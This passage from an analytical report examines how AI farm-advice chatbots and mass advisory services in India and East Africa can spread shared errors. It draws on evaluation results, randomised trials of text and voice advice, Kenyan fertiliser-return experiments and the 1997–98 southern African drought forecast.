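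Kisan Sarathi, an older Indian service, shows how wide the gap between registration and use can be. It is mainly a human service, in which scientists and staff at local farm science centres answer farmers' questions. Press Information Bureau's *The Kisan Sarathi Platform* (2026) reports 29.5 million registered farmers and 1.92 million queries since the launch in July 2021, or about one query for every 15 registered farmers in five years. About 98% of the farmers registered by visiting a farm science centre, and only 21,517 through the mobile app. Many probably never used the service after signing up.

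Kisan Sarathi could still spread shared errors despite receiving few queries. Its experts have also issued 21,900 advisories on 351 commodities, and the platform can send farmers alerts based on where they live and what they grow. A mistake in one of these messages would reach farmers who had not asked anything, even with no AI involved.

Farmer.Chat, a chatbot from the non-profit Digital Green, is better documented. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, reported more than 15,000 users and 300,000 queries in about a year. By early 2026 it had received more than 1.5 million queries in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria, according to Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*. The number of users understates its reach because many of the Kenyan users are extension agents or "lead farmers", who each support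 15 to 30 others. One answer may therefore affect dozens of fields.

The smallest systems here are the five pilots of the AIEP initiative, which the Gates Foundation funded in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. One pilot built on Farmer.Chat. The bean farmer's question described earlier comes from Collis and colleagues' account of these pilots. Their companion paper, *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025), cites a survey of digital farm services in Kenya in which only about 27% of registered users used a service repeatedly and saw a benefit.

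There is less evidence on how many farmers act on a chatbot's advice. In the AIEP survey of more than 800 users, a third did not find the information easy to understand, although 30% of them had a university degree or another higher qualification. Ordinary smallholders would presumably have found it harder to understand.

A rough calculation shows how these filters combine. If the Kenyan figure of 27% applied to MahaVISTAAR's three million downloads, the app would have about 800,000 regular users. If a tenth of them asked about the same pest in one season, and three in ten of those followed a wrong answer, one mistake would harm about 24,000 farms. That is far fewer than the 38.8 million farmers who received the monsoon forecasts, but the affected farms would be concentrated where the pest was.

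### One question, step by step

If a farmer in Bihar phones a chatbot to ask how to treat a pest in her paddy, her question passes through several pieces of software. Each can fail for her alone or for many callers at once.

The first is speech recognition. Some errors affect only one caller, such as those caused by a bad line, a passing tractor or an unusual accent. Others recur whenever people pronounce a word in a certain way. Collis and colleagues give the example of "mushroom", which some Hindi speakers pronounce "mushraum". The software transcribed it as a similar-sounding Hindi word, which the translation model turned into "mosquitoes". Any mushroom grower with that pronunciation could get the same irrelevant answer.

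The same translation error can appear in several services, because few developers build their own translation models. Hindi speakers may spell the word for paddy "dhaan" or "dhan", and the models from Google and Bhashini, the Indian government's language platform, sometimes translate these spellings as "money". These mistakes waste a call but seldom damage a crop, because a farmer who asks about paddy and hears about money knows something has gone wrong. An error in translating the answer is more dangerous because the advice can still sound sensible, for example if the software changes "teaspoon" to "tablespoon".

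These errors also vary by language, and so partly by region. Three of the AIEP partners trained a speech model for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, that was the best available at the time. But translation models lost much of the meaning when given its transcripts, probably because Gikuyu has no standard way of writing certain accent marks and the translation models are sensitive to them. English and Swahili speakers in the same county would not have had this problem.

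Next, the system identifies the crop and the place, and requests any outside data it needs. A wrong forecast misleads everyone in the district, not just one farmer as a wrong location does. In 2024 Farmer.Chat got its weather forecasts from Tomorrow.io and its disease diagnoses from Plantix, both outside companies, so its advice could be wrong even if its own software worked correctly.

The system then searches its retrieval corpus and can pick the wrong passage because of how one farmer phrased her question. Singh and colleagues describe a user who asked Farmer.Chat about late blight in coffee and received facts about bacterial blight. But rephrasing the question does not help if the document itself is wrong. If a manual misprinted a pesticide dose as 20 ml per litre of water instead of 2 ml, every farmer who asked about that pest on that crop could receive ten times the right dose. MahaVISTAAR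 shows farmers its sources, which helps an expert find such a mistake, but a farmer who sees the name of a research institute is more likely to trust the dose.

Most of the AIEP teams collected between a few dozen and more than a hundred sources, which qualified staff had to check by hand. Collis and colleagues consider much of this work duplicated and propose a common corpus for all services. Like any single source of advice, a common corpus should reduce the number of mistakes but spread the remaining ones more widely. One correction would fix a misprint in every service, but fewer teams would have a chance to notice it.

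The base model writes the answer. Because it chooses words partly at random, two farmers who ask the same question may get different replies, and only one may contain a slip. If the model has learned something false, such as that a soybean weedkiller is safe on sesame, most replies on the subject will contain that error. The same error will appear in other products built on the model, unless their documents or checks correct it. How often models from different companies share such errors is a separate question.

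*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for pest advice in Ghana that stores answers once extension officers have approved them. A farmer gets a stored answer instead of a new one if the question concerns the same crop, pest and growth stage as an earlier question, and is similar enough in its description and location. In a test with 1,240 simulated queries, the system answered 59.6% this way.

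Reusing answers improves safety because an officer has checked every stored answer, and officers also check each new draft. But an officer who misses a wrong dose in one draft has in effect approved it for many farmers. Location accounts for 60% of the score used to decide whether to reuse an answer, so a bad answer would spread mostly within one area. Fewer farmers would receive it, but they would be neighbours, who would otherwise be the first to help one another.

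The last step is a safety filter. It may miss a dangerous answer because of how the answer is worded, which affects one farmer, or because it lacks a rule, which affects everyone. Pezego's filter compares each draft with a database of registered pesticides, permitted growth stages and dose limits. A check like this would probably have stopped Wu's recipe if the database had listed the crops each weedkiller is safe on. But Pezego also writes its drafts from a pesticide database. If the same wrong entry supplied both the dose and the limit, the filter would approve the error.

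The warning on Wu's chatbot was a much weaker safeguard. Such warnings appear with good and bad answers alike, so they don't help a farmer decide which answers to doubt. By the time Wu received the recipe, he had been ignoring the warning for months without harm.

### What the tests have measured

Minkoff, Balasubramanian and colleagues reviewed the tests available for farm chatbots and found no widely accepted way to assess their accuracy or trustworthiness. Developers therefore measure different things, so two high scores may not be comparable.

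The 2024 evaluation of Farmer.Chat found that the system answered about 75% of queries. 66% of the failures occurred because the corpus did not contain enough information. The evaluation also used a language model to break answers into separate statements and compare each one with the documents the system had retrieved. On this measure, called faithfulness, nearly 80% of answers scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 10% scored below 0.3.

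Measuring faithfulness helps detect statements the model has invented, but not errors in the source, which are the most certain to be shared. An answer that accurately repeated the misprinted dose of 20 ml would get a perfect score.

Digital Green's 2026 evaluation avoids this problem by comparing models' answers with facts approved by agricultural experts. Singh and colleagues took real questions from farmers, had experts write or correct the answers, and split those answers into short facts, such as a dose and its timing. They tested several models on 1,197 questions from Bihar kept out of the training data. The table shows the results for GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, before and after further training on farm advice.

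| Training of GPT-4o Mini | Share of the experts' facts that appeared in the answer | Share of the answer's facts that matched the experts' |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 64.3% |
| 12,000 examples from experts | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| 62,000 examples, partly AI-generated | 23.6% | 54.9% |
| 130,000 examples, partly AI-generated | 43.8% | 66.2% |

A statement missing from the experts' list may still be true, so the right-hand column does not mean that a third to a half of the advice was wrong. A smaller test with 200 questions about pesticides, in which the team looked for direct contradictions of the experts' facts, is a better guide to harmful errors. The rate was 3.2% for the original models and 1.4% for the specially trained ones, which had an extra step that turned the facts into a conversational reply. That is about six contradictions against three, so the difference could easily be due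 to chance. Doses more than double the recommended amount were rare, with at most two cases in any version. Most of the models in the evaluation date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

The third row of the table shows how a routine update can affect all users at once. After the team added tens of thousands of training examples, the model recalled fewer of the experts' facts than it had before any farm training. The team found the drop in testing, but if a service had released that version untested, every user would have started getting poorer answers on the same day.

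Training facts into a model also makes individual mistakes harder to remove. An operator can correct a bad document by editing it, but correcting a fact inside the model may mean retraining it. Four experts reviewed the answers, but a second person independently scored only a fifth of them. On those answers, the two reviewers agreed on doses and other quantities more than 90% of the time, but errors could remain in the answers that only one person saw.

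Collis and colleagues used a smaller test of 114 questions. Agronomists in Kenya and India wrote the reference answers, then rated several models' replies on correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and whether a farmer could act on them. All the models scored very highly, with no significant differences between them. The team also found it hard to write questions with one right answer, because good advice often depends on what grew on the plot last year, how much fertiliser it has already received and what the farmer can afford.

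Chatbots disagreed more in a comparison by the Borlaug Institute for South Asia (BISA), a research organisation. In *Can AI Teach Farmers?*, Durgude asked four chatbots for a crop calendar and compared their answers with standard practice. The recommended sowing date was 30 March. ChatGPT gave 1 March, DeepSeek 15 March, Gemini 1 April and a chatbot called Julious 15 April. Durgude describes DeepSeek as the closest, although by these dates Gemini was closest, at two days late. He doesn't give the number of questions, so the ranking is weak evidence of which chatbot is most accurate.

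Two of the chatbots' sowing dates were early and two were late, and their average was only about a week before the standard date. If a district's farmers had consulted all four chatbots, they would have spread their sowing over six weeks, with some close to the right date, whereas if they had all used ChatGPT, they would all have sown about a month early. The fertiliser errors varied less. The chatbots often left out the advice to split fertiliser into several applications, which reduces waste and helps the crop absorb it. Because most of them made this mistake, using several would have given farmers little protection against it.

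*Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) reports the highest score, 97.53% accuracy for Krishi Sathi, a chatbot for Indian farmers. The chatbot also completed 97.53% of queries, so the accuracy figure may partly measure whether it produced an answer at all. Pezego's researchers tested whether each answer met every safety rule and found that 94% did. They used a language model to judge the answers, after checking that its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human experts.

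These tests mostly reward a chatbot for answering, though declining is sometimes safest. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) proposes a test that includes whether a chatbot refuses high-risk requests. A chatbot that passed it might have told Wu to consult a technician before mixing four chemicals.

### Why an average score cannot reveal shared errors

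Suppose a chatbot scores 97.5% on a test with 1,000 questions. It might have a 2.5% chance of error on every question, or it might answer 975 questions correctly every time and the other 25 wrongly every time. The expected score is the same in both cases. But if the errors are random, a farmer who gets a bad answer probably has neighbours who asked the same question and got a good one, whereas if they are fixed, everyone who asks one of the 25 questions gets bad advice.

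Let pᵢ be the chance that the chatbot answers question i wrongly, and let p be the average of these chances over all the questions. If two farmers ask the same randomly chosen question, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = Var(pᵢ) / [p(1−p)].

With random slips, every pᵢ is 2.5%, so the variance is zero and ρ is 0. With fixed errors, every pᵢ is 0 or 1, and ρ is 1. A test that asks each question once estimates p but not the variance of pᵢ, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

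Asking every question twice would be enough to distinguish random slips from fixed errors. If the errors were random, the chatbot would on average get fewer than one question in 1,000 wrong both times, but if they were fixed, it would get all 25 wrong again. A realistic test would vary the wording, the speaker's voice and the day to find out which errors persist. Durgude noticed that the length of a chatbot's answer to the same question changed from day to day, but he doesn't report whether the errors changed too.

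The 2026 tests by Singh and colleagues give some evidence that errors cluster by subject. They combined the two measures in the table into a single score for each crop and topic. The specially trained model averaged 61.1% on irrigation but only 22.7% on when to harvest vegetables. Each score is imprecise because the 211 questions were divided among 19 groups. If the gap is real, vegetable growers who ask when to harvest are much more likely to get poor answers together than the overall average suggests.

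Farmers' questions cluster too. About 20% of the question types on Farmer.Chat account for 70% of the volume, which makes two randomly chosen questions at least 2.6 times as likely to be of the same type as they would be if all types were equally common. Questions also cluster by season. In Kenya, those about pests and diseases rose sharply in March and April 2024, the peak of the growing season. If there were 1,000 question types and a pest outbreak led 30% of users to ask the same one, the chance that two users asked the same type of question would rise from about 0.3% to at least 9%. An error that affected a few scattered farmers in an ordinary month could then affect a large part of a district.

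Digital Green's experts prioritise common questions when they choose which answers to review, so the questions that most farmers ask should have the most reliable answers. This works well for familiar problems but less well for a new pest, because thousands of farmers may ask about it before an expert has reviewed a single answer.

### Tailored answers and human advisers

Tailoring a chatbot's answers reduces shared errors more across a country than within a village. A farmer with young maize on sandy soil should get different advice from one with mature maize on clay, so even their bad advice will often differ. For farmers who live far apart, developers can fairly argue that this makes a chatbot less prone to shared errors than a text message sent to a million phones. Neighbours, however, tend to have similar soil, the same weather and the same crops at the same stage, so accurate tailoring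 gives them nearly the same answer. Tailoring still has some value in this case, since a village that gets bad advice can still get help from outside.

Current chatbots may also tailor advice less than their developers hope. Users who would not recommend the AIEP pilots complained mainly that the information was incomplete or not relevant enough. The 2026 evaluation of Farmer.Chat starts from the problem that general models give vague advice, such as to apply fertiliser "appropriately". More specific advice will help farmers more when it is correct, but a precise dose that is wrong is more dangerous than vague advice.

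Human agents also make mistakes, but none of the tests described here made a fair comparison by giving agents and chatbots the same questions. The AIEP team treated agronomists' ratings as the truth, Digital Green scored its models against facts that experts had approved, and Durgude gave standard practice a perfect score by definition. These tests could not show a chatbot doing better than the human standard, yet a farmer's alternative to a chatbot is usually an overworked agent or nobody. Kenyan agents told Singh and colleagues that farmers often asked them about subjects beyond their expertise, which delayed accurate advice.

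Users of Farmer.Chat describe benefits over the older service. One woman in Meru County used the chatbot's advice to treat a cow with lumpy skin disease, which saved her the vet's fee and the wait. Others liked being able to ask question after question, which they hesitated to do with a human adviser. But a farmer who skips the vet also loses someone who might notice the chatbot's mistakes. Some users, such as a lead farmer from the same county who said "I always get the right answer," trust the chatbot more than its test results justify.

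Other lead farmers were more careful, trying the advice on a small part of their own land and passing it on only if it worked. This is an excellent safeguard for a fast-acting chemical. Wu's seedlings died within a day, so spraying a single row first would have saved the rest of the field. Testing first does not work for a sowing date, because the planting season is over by the time a trial plot shows that the date was wrong.

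Human advisers may also stop being an independent check as they adopt the same tools. Extension workers are among Farmer.Chat's keenest users, and Collis and colleagues report that another chatbot, Ama Krushi, had been given to almost 10,000 of them in two Indian states by 2025. At roughly 1,000 farms per worker, they are responsible for about ten million farms. A farmer who doubts an app's answer may get the same answer from an extension worker she trusts.

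## Trials of farm advice sent by phone and radio

About a third to a half of the Indian farmers surveyed about the 2025 monsoon forecasts said they had changed their plans. Researchers who track what farmers buy find a much smaller response to mass advice. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign people or villages to a treatment at random, so that any later difference between the groups is due to either the treatment or chance.

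### Six text-message trials in East Africa

Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change*, report six trials with more than 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda between 2015 and 2019. All six programmes sent text messages about agricultural lime, a cheap powder that makes soil less acidic, and four also recommended particular fertilisers. Among farmers who got no messages, only 32% recognised lime as a remedy for acidity.

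Three groups ran the programmes: KALRO, a Kenyan public research agency; Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation working with PxD; and One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that sells farmers seed and fertiliser on credit. One Acre Fund counted the lime orders it received. The other two gave discount coupons to every farmer in their trials, including those who got no texts, and counted how many were redeemed at local shops.

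| Programme | Farmers | Share acting as the lime advice recommended, without texts | Odds ratio for lime (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KALRO, Kenya, 2015 | 773 | 12% | 0.87 (0.53–1.42) |
| IPA and PxD, Kenya, 2016 | 1,897 | 25% | 1.15 (0.86–1.54) |
| IPA and PxD, Kenya, 2017 | 5,890 | 30% | 1.31 (1.10–1.56) |
| One Acre Fund, Kenya, 2017 | 4,884 | 10% | 1.38 (1.14–1.67) |
| One Acre Fund, Kenya, 2018 | 32,572 | 32% | 1.15 (1.08–1.22) |
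| One Acre Fund, Rwanda, 2018 | 82,873 | 4% | 1.17 (1.04–1.32) |
| All six combined | 128,889 | | 1.19 (1.11–1.27) |

The odds of buying lime are the number of farmers who buy it divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio of 1.19 means the texts raised those odds by 19%. If 12% of farmers would have bought lime without the texts, the texts would raise that share to about 14%. Across everything the programmes recommended, the combined odds ratio was 1.22, and the share of farmers who followed the advice rose by 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1 to 3. The odds ratios in the table vary considerably, but Fabregas and colleagues could not rule out that the true ratio was the same everywhere and the differences were due to chance.

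In the four trials with both kinds of data, the estimated effect on lime use was about a fifth larger when farmers reported their own behaviour than when researchers counted purchases. Some of the gap may be due to farmers buying lime elsewhere. But in the 2017 trial by IPA and PxD, 17% of those who said they had used lime without redeeming a coupon named a shop that had not stocked any, compared with 9% of other farmers.

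Most refinements to the messages, such as adding details about local soil or a follow-up call from a field officer, made no detectable difference to what farmers bought. The effect of the texts seemed to fade by the next season unless farmers got new ones. Farmers who already knew about lime responded about as much as those who had never heard of it, so the texts seem to have worked partly as reminders. This suggests that knowing more about a subject does not make farmers more selective about messages on it, which is a little worrying if the advice is bad. Few farmers checked the advice. Fewer than 1% of One Acre Fund's farmers used its free hotline, and when IPA and PxD offered a call on request, only 13% asked for one.

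The lime advice was slightly wrong for some of the farmers who received it. Agronomists usually consider soil too acidic for maize below a pH of 5.5. Fabregas and colleagues found that 68% of soil tests in the areas where the programmes recommended lime fell below that level, so by that standard about a third of the farms did not need it. The harm was small, because lime raised yields about as much on One Acre Fund's test plots above the threshold as on those below it, and farmers who got texts spent less than a dollar more on lime than those who did not.

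The trials did not measure harvests, so the gain to farmers is calculated from other experiments. It comes to about 25 cents a season from lime and 7 cents from fertiliser, averaged over all the farmers who got texts, including the great majority who ignored them. Seven texts cost less than one cent if an organisation sends them in bulk, which gives a benefit-cost ratio of 46 to 1. Wrong messages cost just as little, so the price does not discourage an organisation from sending them.

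### Recorded advice in Gujarat and Odisha

Text messages hold little advice, and farmers may follow a fuller service more closely. Cole and Fernando (2020), in *'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice*, tested a fuller service, delivered by phone, with 1,200 cotton-growing households in 40 villages in the Indian state of Gujarat. The service sent a recorded message every week on subjects such as weather and pests. Farmers could also call in, record a question and get a recorded answer from an agronomist. In the trial, 400 households got free access to the service, another 400 got free access plus one training session a year, and the remaining 400 got neither.

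Farmers liked the service. Over two years, nearly 90% of those with access called in and 40% asked a question. They used it for about seven hours on average. By the end, they rated their trust in phone advice 5.8 points higher on a scale of ten than farmers without access did, and they were 66 percentage points more likely to say they used phone information in their decisions.

Farmers changed their purchases much less. The share using a cotton seed that the service recommended rose by about 6 percentage points, as did the share using a recommended insecticide, imidacloprid. But Cole and Fernando tested many outcomes, and after they corrected for this, chance could explain the gains in recommended inputs. So a farmer may consult an adviser often and trust it without changing much of what she does.

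Households with access to the service also spent about 8% more on farming, mainly on seed and irrigation, but Cole and Fernando found no clear gain in yields or profits. The trial was too small to detect a rise in yields of less than about 11.5%. They cite a pooled analysis of similar services that found an average gain of 4%, with a range from nothing to 8%. At 4%, the extra spending would have paid off. If the advice had been wrong, farmers would have lost that spending as well as part of the crop.

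A later trial was large enough to detect smaller effects. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) randomised the roll-out of Ama Krushi, a recorded-voice phone service, among 13,675 rice farmers in the state of Odisha. The service is separate from the chatbot of the same name. The state set aside five of its thirty districts for the evaluation, according to Precision Development's *Customized digital advice can help farmers reduce crop loss*. In the survey data, Cole and colleagues found that farmers with access knew more, followed more of the recommended practices, harvested slightly more rice and were much less likely to lose a crop.

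The benefit came mostly in places hit by certain kinds of bad weather. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, written by some of the researchers, reports harvests nearly 10% higher after heavy rain and 21% less severe crop loss in a dry year. It puts the return at $9 to $15 for each dollar spent. This is good evidence for central advice, since the service seems to have reduced the damage when many farms were in trouble at once. But a wrong message in such a season would presumably do more harm than in an ordinary one.

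Many of these researchers have ties to PxD. Cole co-founded it, Kremer sits on its board, and two of the researchers on the Odisha trial work there. Random assignment limits how far these ties could have affected the results, as do the purchase records in East Africa.

### Trials of AI advisers

Most trials of AI farm advisers are too recent to have produced results. The largest by number of villages tests Farmer.Chat, Digital Green's chatbot. According to its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, researchers plan to follow about 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, divided into four groups, over two seasons. They will measure knowledge, farming practices, yields and income. An April 2026 update to the registry says the trial will provide "some of the first causal evidence" on generative AI in agricultural extension.

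A second trial of the chatbot began in June 2026 in Ethiopia's Oromia region and runs until the end of 2027. It covers about 2,600 farmers in 317 villages, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a smaller pilot in Kenya that gives farmers and local service providers a chatbot on WhatsApp. The pilot ends in January 2027.

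*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, is a trial with 1,680 households in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria. All of these farmers have access to the AI tool, so the trial can compare ways of presenting advice and risk but cannot test whether farmers do better with AI than without it.

The most similar completed trial involved small businesses. Delecourt, Holtz, Koning and their co-authors gave randomly chosen Kenyan entrepreneurs a business adviser over WhatsApp, based on OpenAI's GPT-4. They detected no average effect on business performance, but entrepreneurs who were doing well at the start gained 0.27 standard deviations more from the adviser than those who were doing badly. If farmers respond the same way, a satisfactory average could hide losses among the weakest farmers, who can least afford them. GPT-4 is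 an old model, and a current one might give better advice.

The farm trials should show whether a chatbot helps in an ordinary season. Two seasons are too few to measure a rare shared error.

### A national recommendation that lost money

An older set of experiments shows more clearly how much a farmer can lose by following official advice. Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommended that maize farmers use hybrid seed, with one fertiliser at planting and another, called top dressing, when the plants were knee-high. It based this on results from experimental farms, where seed and fertiliser had raised yields by 40% to 100%. In *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008) tested whether following the recommendation was profitable on ordinary farms in Busia, a fairly poor district in western Kenya.

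Starting in July 2000, they ran six trials over three years with International Child Support, a Dutch charity. They chose farmers at random from lists of parents at local schools, and on each farm a field officer measured out three neighbouring plots of 30 square metres. In the first trials, one plot got only top dressing, another got the full official package, and on the third the farmer grew maize as usual, with traditional seed and no fertiliser. Several trials compared doses of a quarter, a half and a whole teaspoon of top dressing in each planting hole. The charity paid for the seed and fertiliser, helped the farmers apply them and weighed each harvest.

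Duflo and colleagues calculated the rate of return over a season as

(value of the extra maize − cost of the inputs) / cost of the inputs,

where the extra maize is the difference between the treated plot and the farmer's usual one.

| Treatment | Returns measured | Average rise in yield | Average return | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon of top dressing | 112 | 28% | 4.8% | −27.7% |
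| ½ teaspoon | 202 | 48% | 36.0% | 23.9% |
| 1 teaspoon | 274 | 63% | −10.8% | −16.9% |
| Full official package | 85 | 91% | −38.9% | −49.4% |

The official package nearly doubled the harvest but was the worst investment of the four. For every 1,000 shillings spent on seed and fertiliser, a farmer got back extra maize worth about 611 shillings. That figure uses the high price maize reaches just before the next harvest, so a farmer who sold immediately would have lost more. The result comes from only 85 observations, but the loss is almost four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The loss at one teaspoon could easily be due to chance, and the gain at half a teaspoon is barely statistically significant.

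The ministry was right that the package raised yields, but it mistakenly recommended what would produce the most maize rather than the most profit for farmers. A chatbot test that checks answers against official documents would miss this kind of error.

A smaller dose for everyone would probably have served farmers in Busia better than a different dose for each. When Duflo and colleagues looked at top dressing alone, they found little sign that it suited some farmers and not others. Education, income, location and other characteristics explained only 8% of the variation in returns, and farmers who did well in one trial did no better than others in the next. Small plots give noisy results, though, so the trials may have missed real differences between farms.

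Most farmers escaped the loss because they did not follow the advice. In the year before the survey, 23.9% had used fertiliser and 17.2% had used hybrid seed, so at most 17.2% could have used the full package. But they also missed a gain, because half a teaspoon of top dressing per hole on all of an average farm's maize would have raised net income by about 15%. Duflo and colleagues suggest that unsuitable official advice is one reason farmers use no fertiliser at all.

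### Human advisers also share errors

The Busia results cast doubt on the idea that human advisers make independent mistakes. The ministry and Kenya's agricultural research institute both recommended a whole teaspoon, which on average lost money. Other extension agents recommended half a teaspoon, the only dose that was clearly profitable. Human advice in Busia was therefore less diverse than the number of advisers suggests, but the diversity was valuable. A national chatbot that relied on the official manual would have recommended only the whole teaspoon.

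People can also make the same error without being given the same instructions. Cole and Fernando describe an audit of 36 farm supply shops near their study area in Gujarat. The shopkeepers seldom adapted their advice to a farmer's pest problem, and they often recommended pesticides that had once worked but no longer controlled the main cotton pests. They were presumably relying on the same outdated experience, and they earned commission on what they sold. A farmer who asked at a second shop might well have heard the same bad advice.

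Mass farming advice also predates AI. Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, recalls a weekly farming programme on India's only television channel in the 1980s and 1990s that gave millions of farmers identical advice. Most of it was too general to act on, so it was both less useful and less dangerous than a chatbot's advice.

These examples weaken the case against a single model. The Kenyan example also weakens one argument for a single model, that a central body can correct a central mistake. The ministry was still recommending hybrid seed and fertiliser for maize in 2008, about five years after the field trials had ended. It could have changed its advice quickly, but somebody first had to measure profits on ordinary farms, and the ministry then had to act on the result.

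### An estimate of how many farmers would follow a bad message

If a government texts a million farmers a recommendation that turns out to be wrong, and they respond as the East African farmers did, the message will lead about 20,000 of them (range 10,000 to 30,000) to follow it. This is an estimate, since the trials tested mostly good advice. The number also depends on how common the practice already is. With an odds ratio of 1.19, the message would add about 7,000 farmers if 4% already did what it recommended, and about 39,000 if 32% did.

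The table compares this with other evidence on how many farmers follow advice. The last column uses the illustrative loss formula from the beginning, in which each victim loses one to eleven units.

| Evidence | Share who follow | Followers per million | Estimated loss for each, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages, East Africa | 2% | 20,000 | 1.2 |
| Phone service, Gujarat (one recommended input) | 6% | 60,000 | 1.6 |
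| Official maize package, Busia (upper limit) | 17% | 172,000 | 2.7 |
| Monsoon forecasts, India (farmers' own reports) | 31–52% | 310,000–520,000 | 4.1–6.2 |

On these figures, a single bad text message is a minor danger. In a village of 200 farmers, about four would follow it, and their neighbours could help them. Only a much more persuasive source, or years of repetition, could lead enough farmers to follow bad advice for each victim's losses to rise steeply.

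The estimate for text messages may be too low for some kinds of advice. Lime is cheap, but it is heavy to carry and takes work to spread. Far more farmers could follow advice that requires no money or extra work, such as a later sowing date. Farmers also pass advice on. In Rwanda, members of One Acre Fund's farmer groups who got no texts had 14% higher odds of buying lime if others in their group got texts than if nobody did. The other One Acre Fund trials showed no such effect. On the other hand, farmers who know their land might reject obviously wrong advice, which the lime trials could not test.

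If farmers ignore most texts, they will also ignore most corrections. Those who acted on the original message probably pay more attention than average, so a correction should reach more than 2% of them. None of these trials sent a correction, so they didn't measure how many it would reach.

### Advice that fails because everyone follows it

All of these trials compare farmers who get advice with farmers who don't. This works well for advice on lime, because one farmer's purchase hardly affects another's harvest, but badly if so many farmers follow the advice that prices change.

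Suppose a chatbot correctly tells farmers that onions have been the most profitable crop in their district. If one farmer in a hundred switches to onions, the price barely moves and switching is profitable. If so many switch that the harvest grows by 30% and the price falls by 40%, onion growers as a group earn 22% less than before, because 1.3 times 0.6 is 0.78. The losers include farmers who had always grown onions and never used the chatbot. Every answer was accurate when the chatbot gave it, so a tester checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. The probability of bad advice, p, is no longer fixed, because it rises with the number of farmers who follow the advice.

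An ordinary trial misses this loss. Let d be the gain from following the advice if prices stay the same, and let m be the loss to every grower when the price falls. A farmer who follows the advice gains d − m, and a grower in the comparison group loses m. The difference between them is

(d − m) − (−m) = d,

so the fall in price disappears from the result. In a small trial this does not matter, because m is close to zero. In a national service m may be larger than d, and then even the farmers who followed the advice are worse off, although the comparison still shows a gain.

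Something similar seems to have happened with market prices in Uganda. The Market Information Service collected the prices of the main crops in major market centres, and local FM stations broadcast them in some districts. Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2009), in *Getting Prices Right*, compared farmers with and without a radio, in districts with and without the service. Farmers with radios may be richer or better informed in other ways, but they would have that advantage in both kinds of district, so comparing the districts largely removes its effect. The results suggested that farmers who heard the broadcasts negotiated higher prices from traders.

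In a 2012 follow-up, the same two economists allowed for effects on the whole market and found that the broadcasts had a minimal average effect on farmers' revenue. A fall in market prices would explain both this result and the earlier one. If informed farmers sell more, the price in town drops, and farmers without radios get less for the same crop. The gap between the two groups widens, but part of it is a loss to farmers without radios rather than a gain from the broadcasts. The broadcasts were accurate, so the losses came from how many people heard them, not from a mistake in the content.

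Researchers can detect price effects if they assign whole markets to a treatment. Bergquist, McIntosh and Startz (2023) did this with a mobile-phone marketplace for crops in Uganda, randomly assigning it among 110 subcounties of about 30,000 people each. Trade increased, and prices in surplus and shortage areas moved closer together, but the average price did not change. Even with units this large, trade carried some of the effect into the comparison markets, and the researchers needed a mathematical model of trade to correct for it. *Scaling Agricultural Policy Interventions* combines a similar model with data from small experiments to study a Ugandan subsidy for modern farm inputs. The average gain and its distribution among households both change when the subsidy reaches the whole country.

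The trials of AI advisers in Kenya and Ethiopia assign the chatbot by village, which should limit how much advice treated farmers pass to untreated neighbours. But villages with and without the chatbot may sell in the same towns, so a change in prices would affect both and would not show up in the comparison.

How much this matters depends on the advice. A message about pest control or the right dose of fertiliser can still help if everybody follows it, although some of the benefit then goes to buyers through lower prices. Smallholders are often buyers themselves. Most farmers in the Busia trials bought more maize than they sold, so a lower price would have helped them. Advice on which crop to plant, or when to sell it, is much more likely to fail, because it helps only while other farmers are doing something else. For this kind of advice, one central system has an advantage over thousands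 of separate advisers, because its operator can count how many farmers have received a recommendation and stop giving it before the market is full.

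## The 1997–98 drought forecast in southern Africa

The trials above mostly tested good advice, so they can't show what happens when a trusted forecast turns out badly across a whole region. Something close to this happened in southern Africa in 1997–98. Forecasters warned that drought was likely because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that tends to reduce the region's rainfall. Farmers, banks and governments all heard the warning, but much of the region had no drought. The forecasters used statistical and physical models and their own judgement, not AI, but their warning spread from a single source, as a national AI forecast does.

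People had good reason to take the warning seriously. Before the 1997–98 season, FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, issued an alert stating that the El Niño of 1991–92 had nearly halved the region's cereal production. Zimbabwe's government had kept exporting grain in 1991 despite early warnings of a shortage. It then spent $340 million to import the same quantity, about four times what it had earned from the exports, according to Orlove and Tosteson's *The Application of Seasonal to Interannual Climate Forecasts Based on El Niño* (1999).

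### From a probability to a certainty

In September 1997 the weather services of 11 countries met international climate scientists in Kadoma, Zimbabwe, to agree on a forecast. Several organisations had been publishing competing forecasts, which confused users, and the organisers wanted a single regional outlook that national services would follow. Agreeing on one forecast removed some of the disagreement that might have kept a mistake from reaching everyone.

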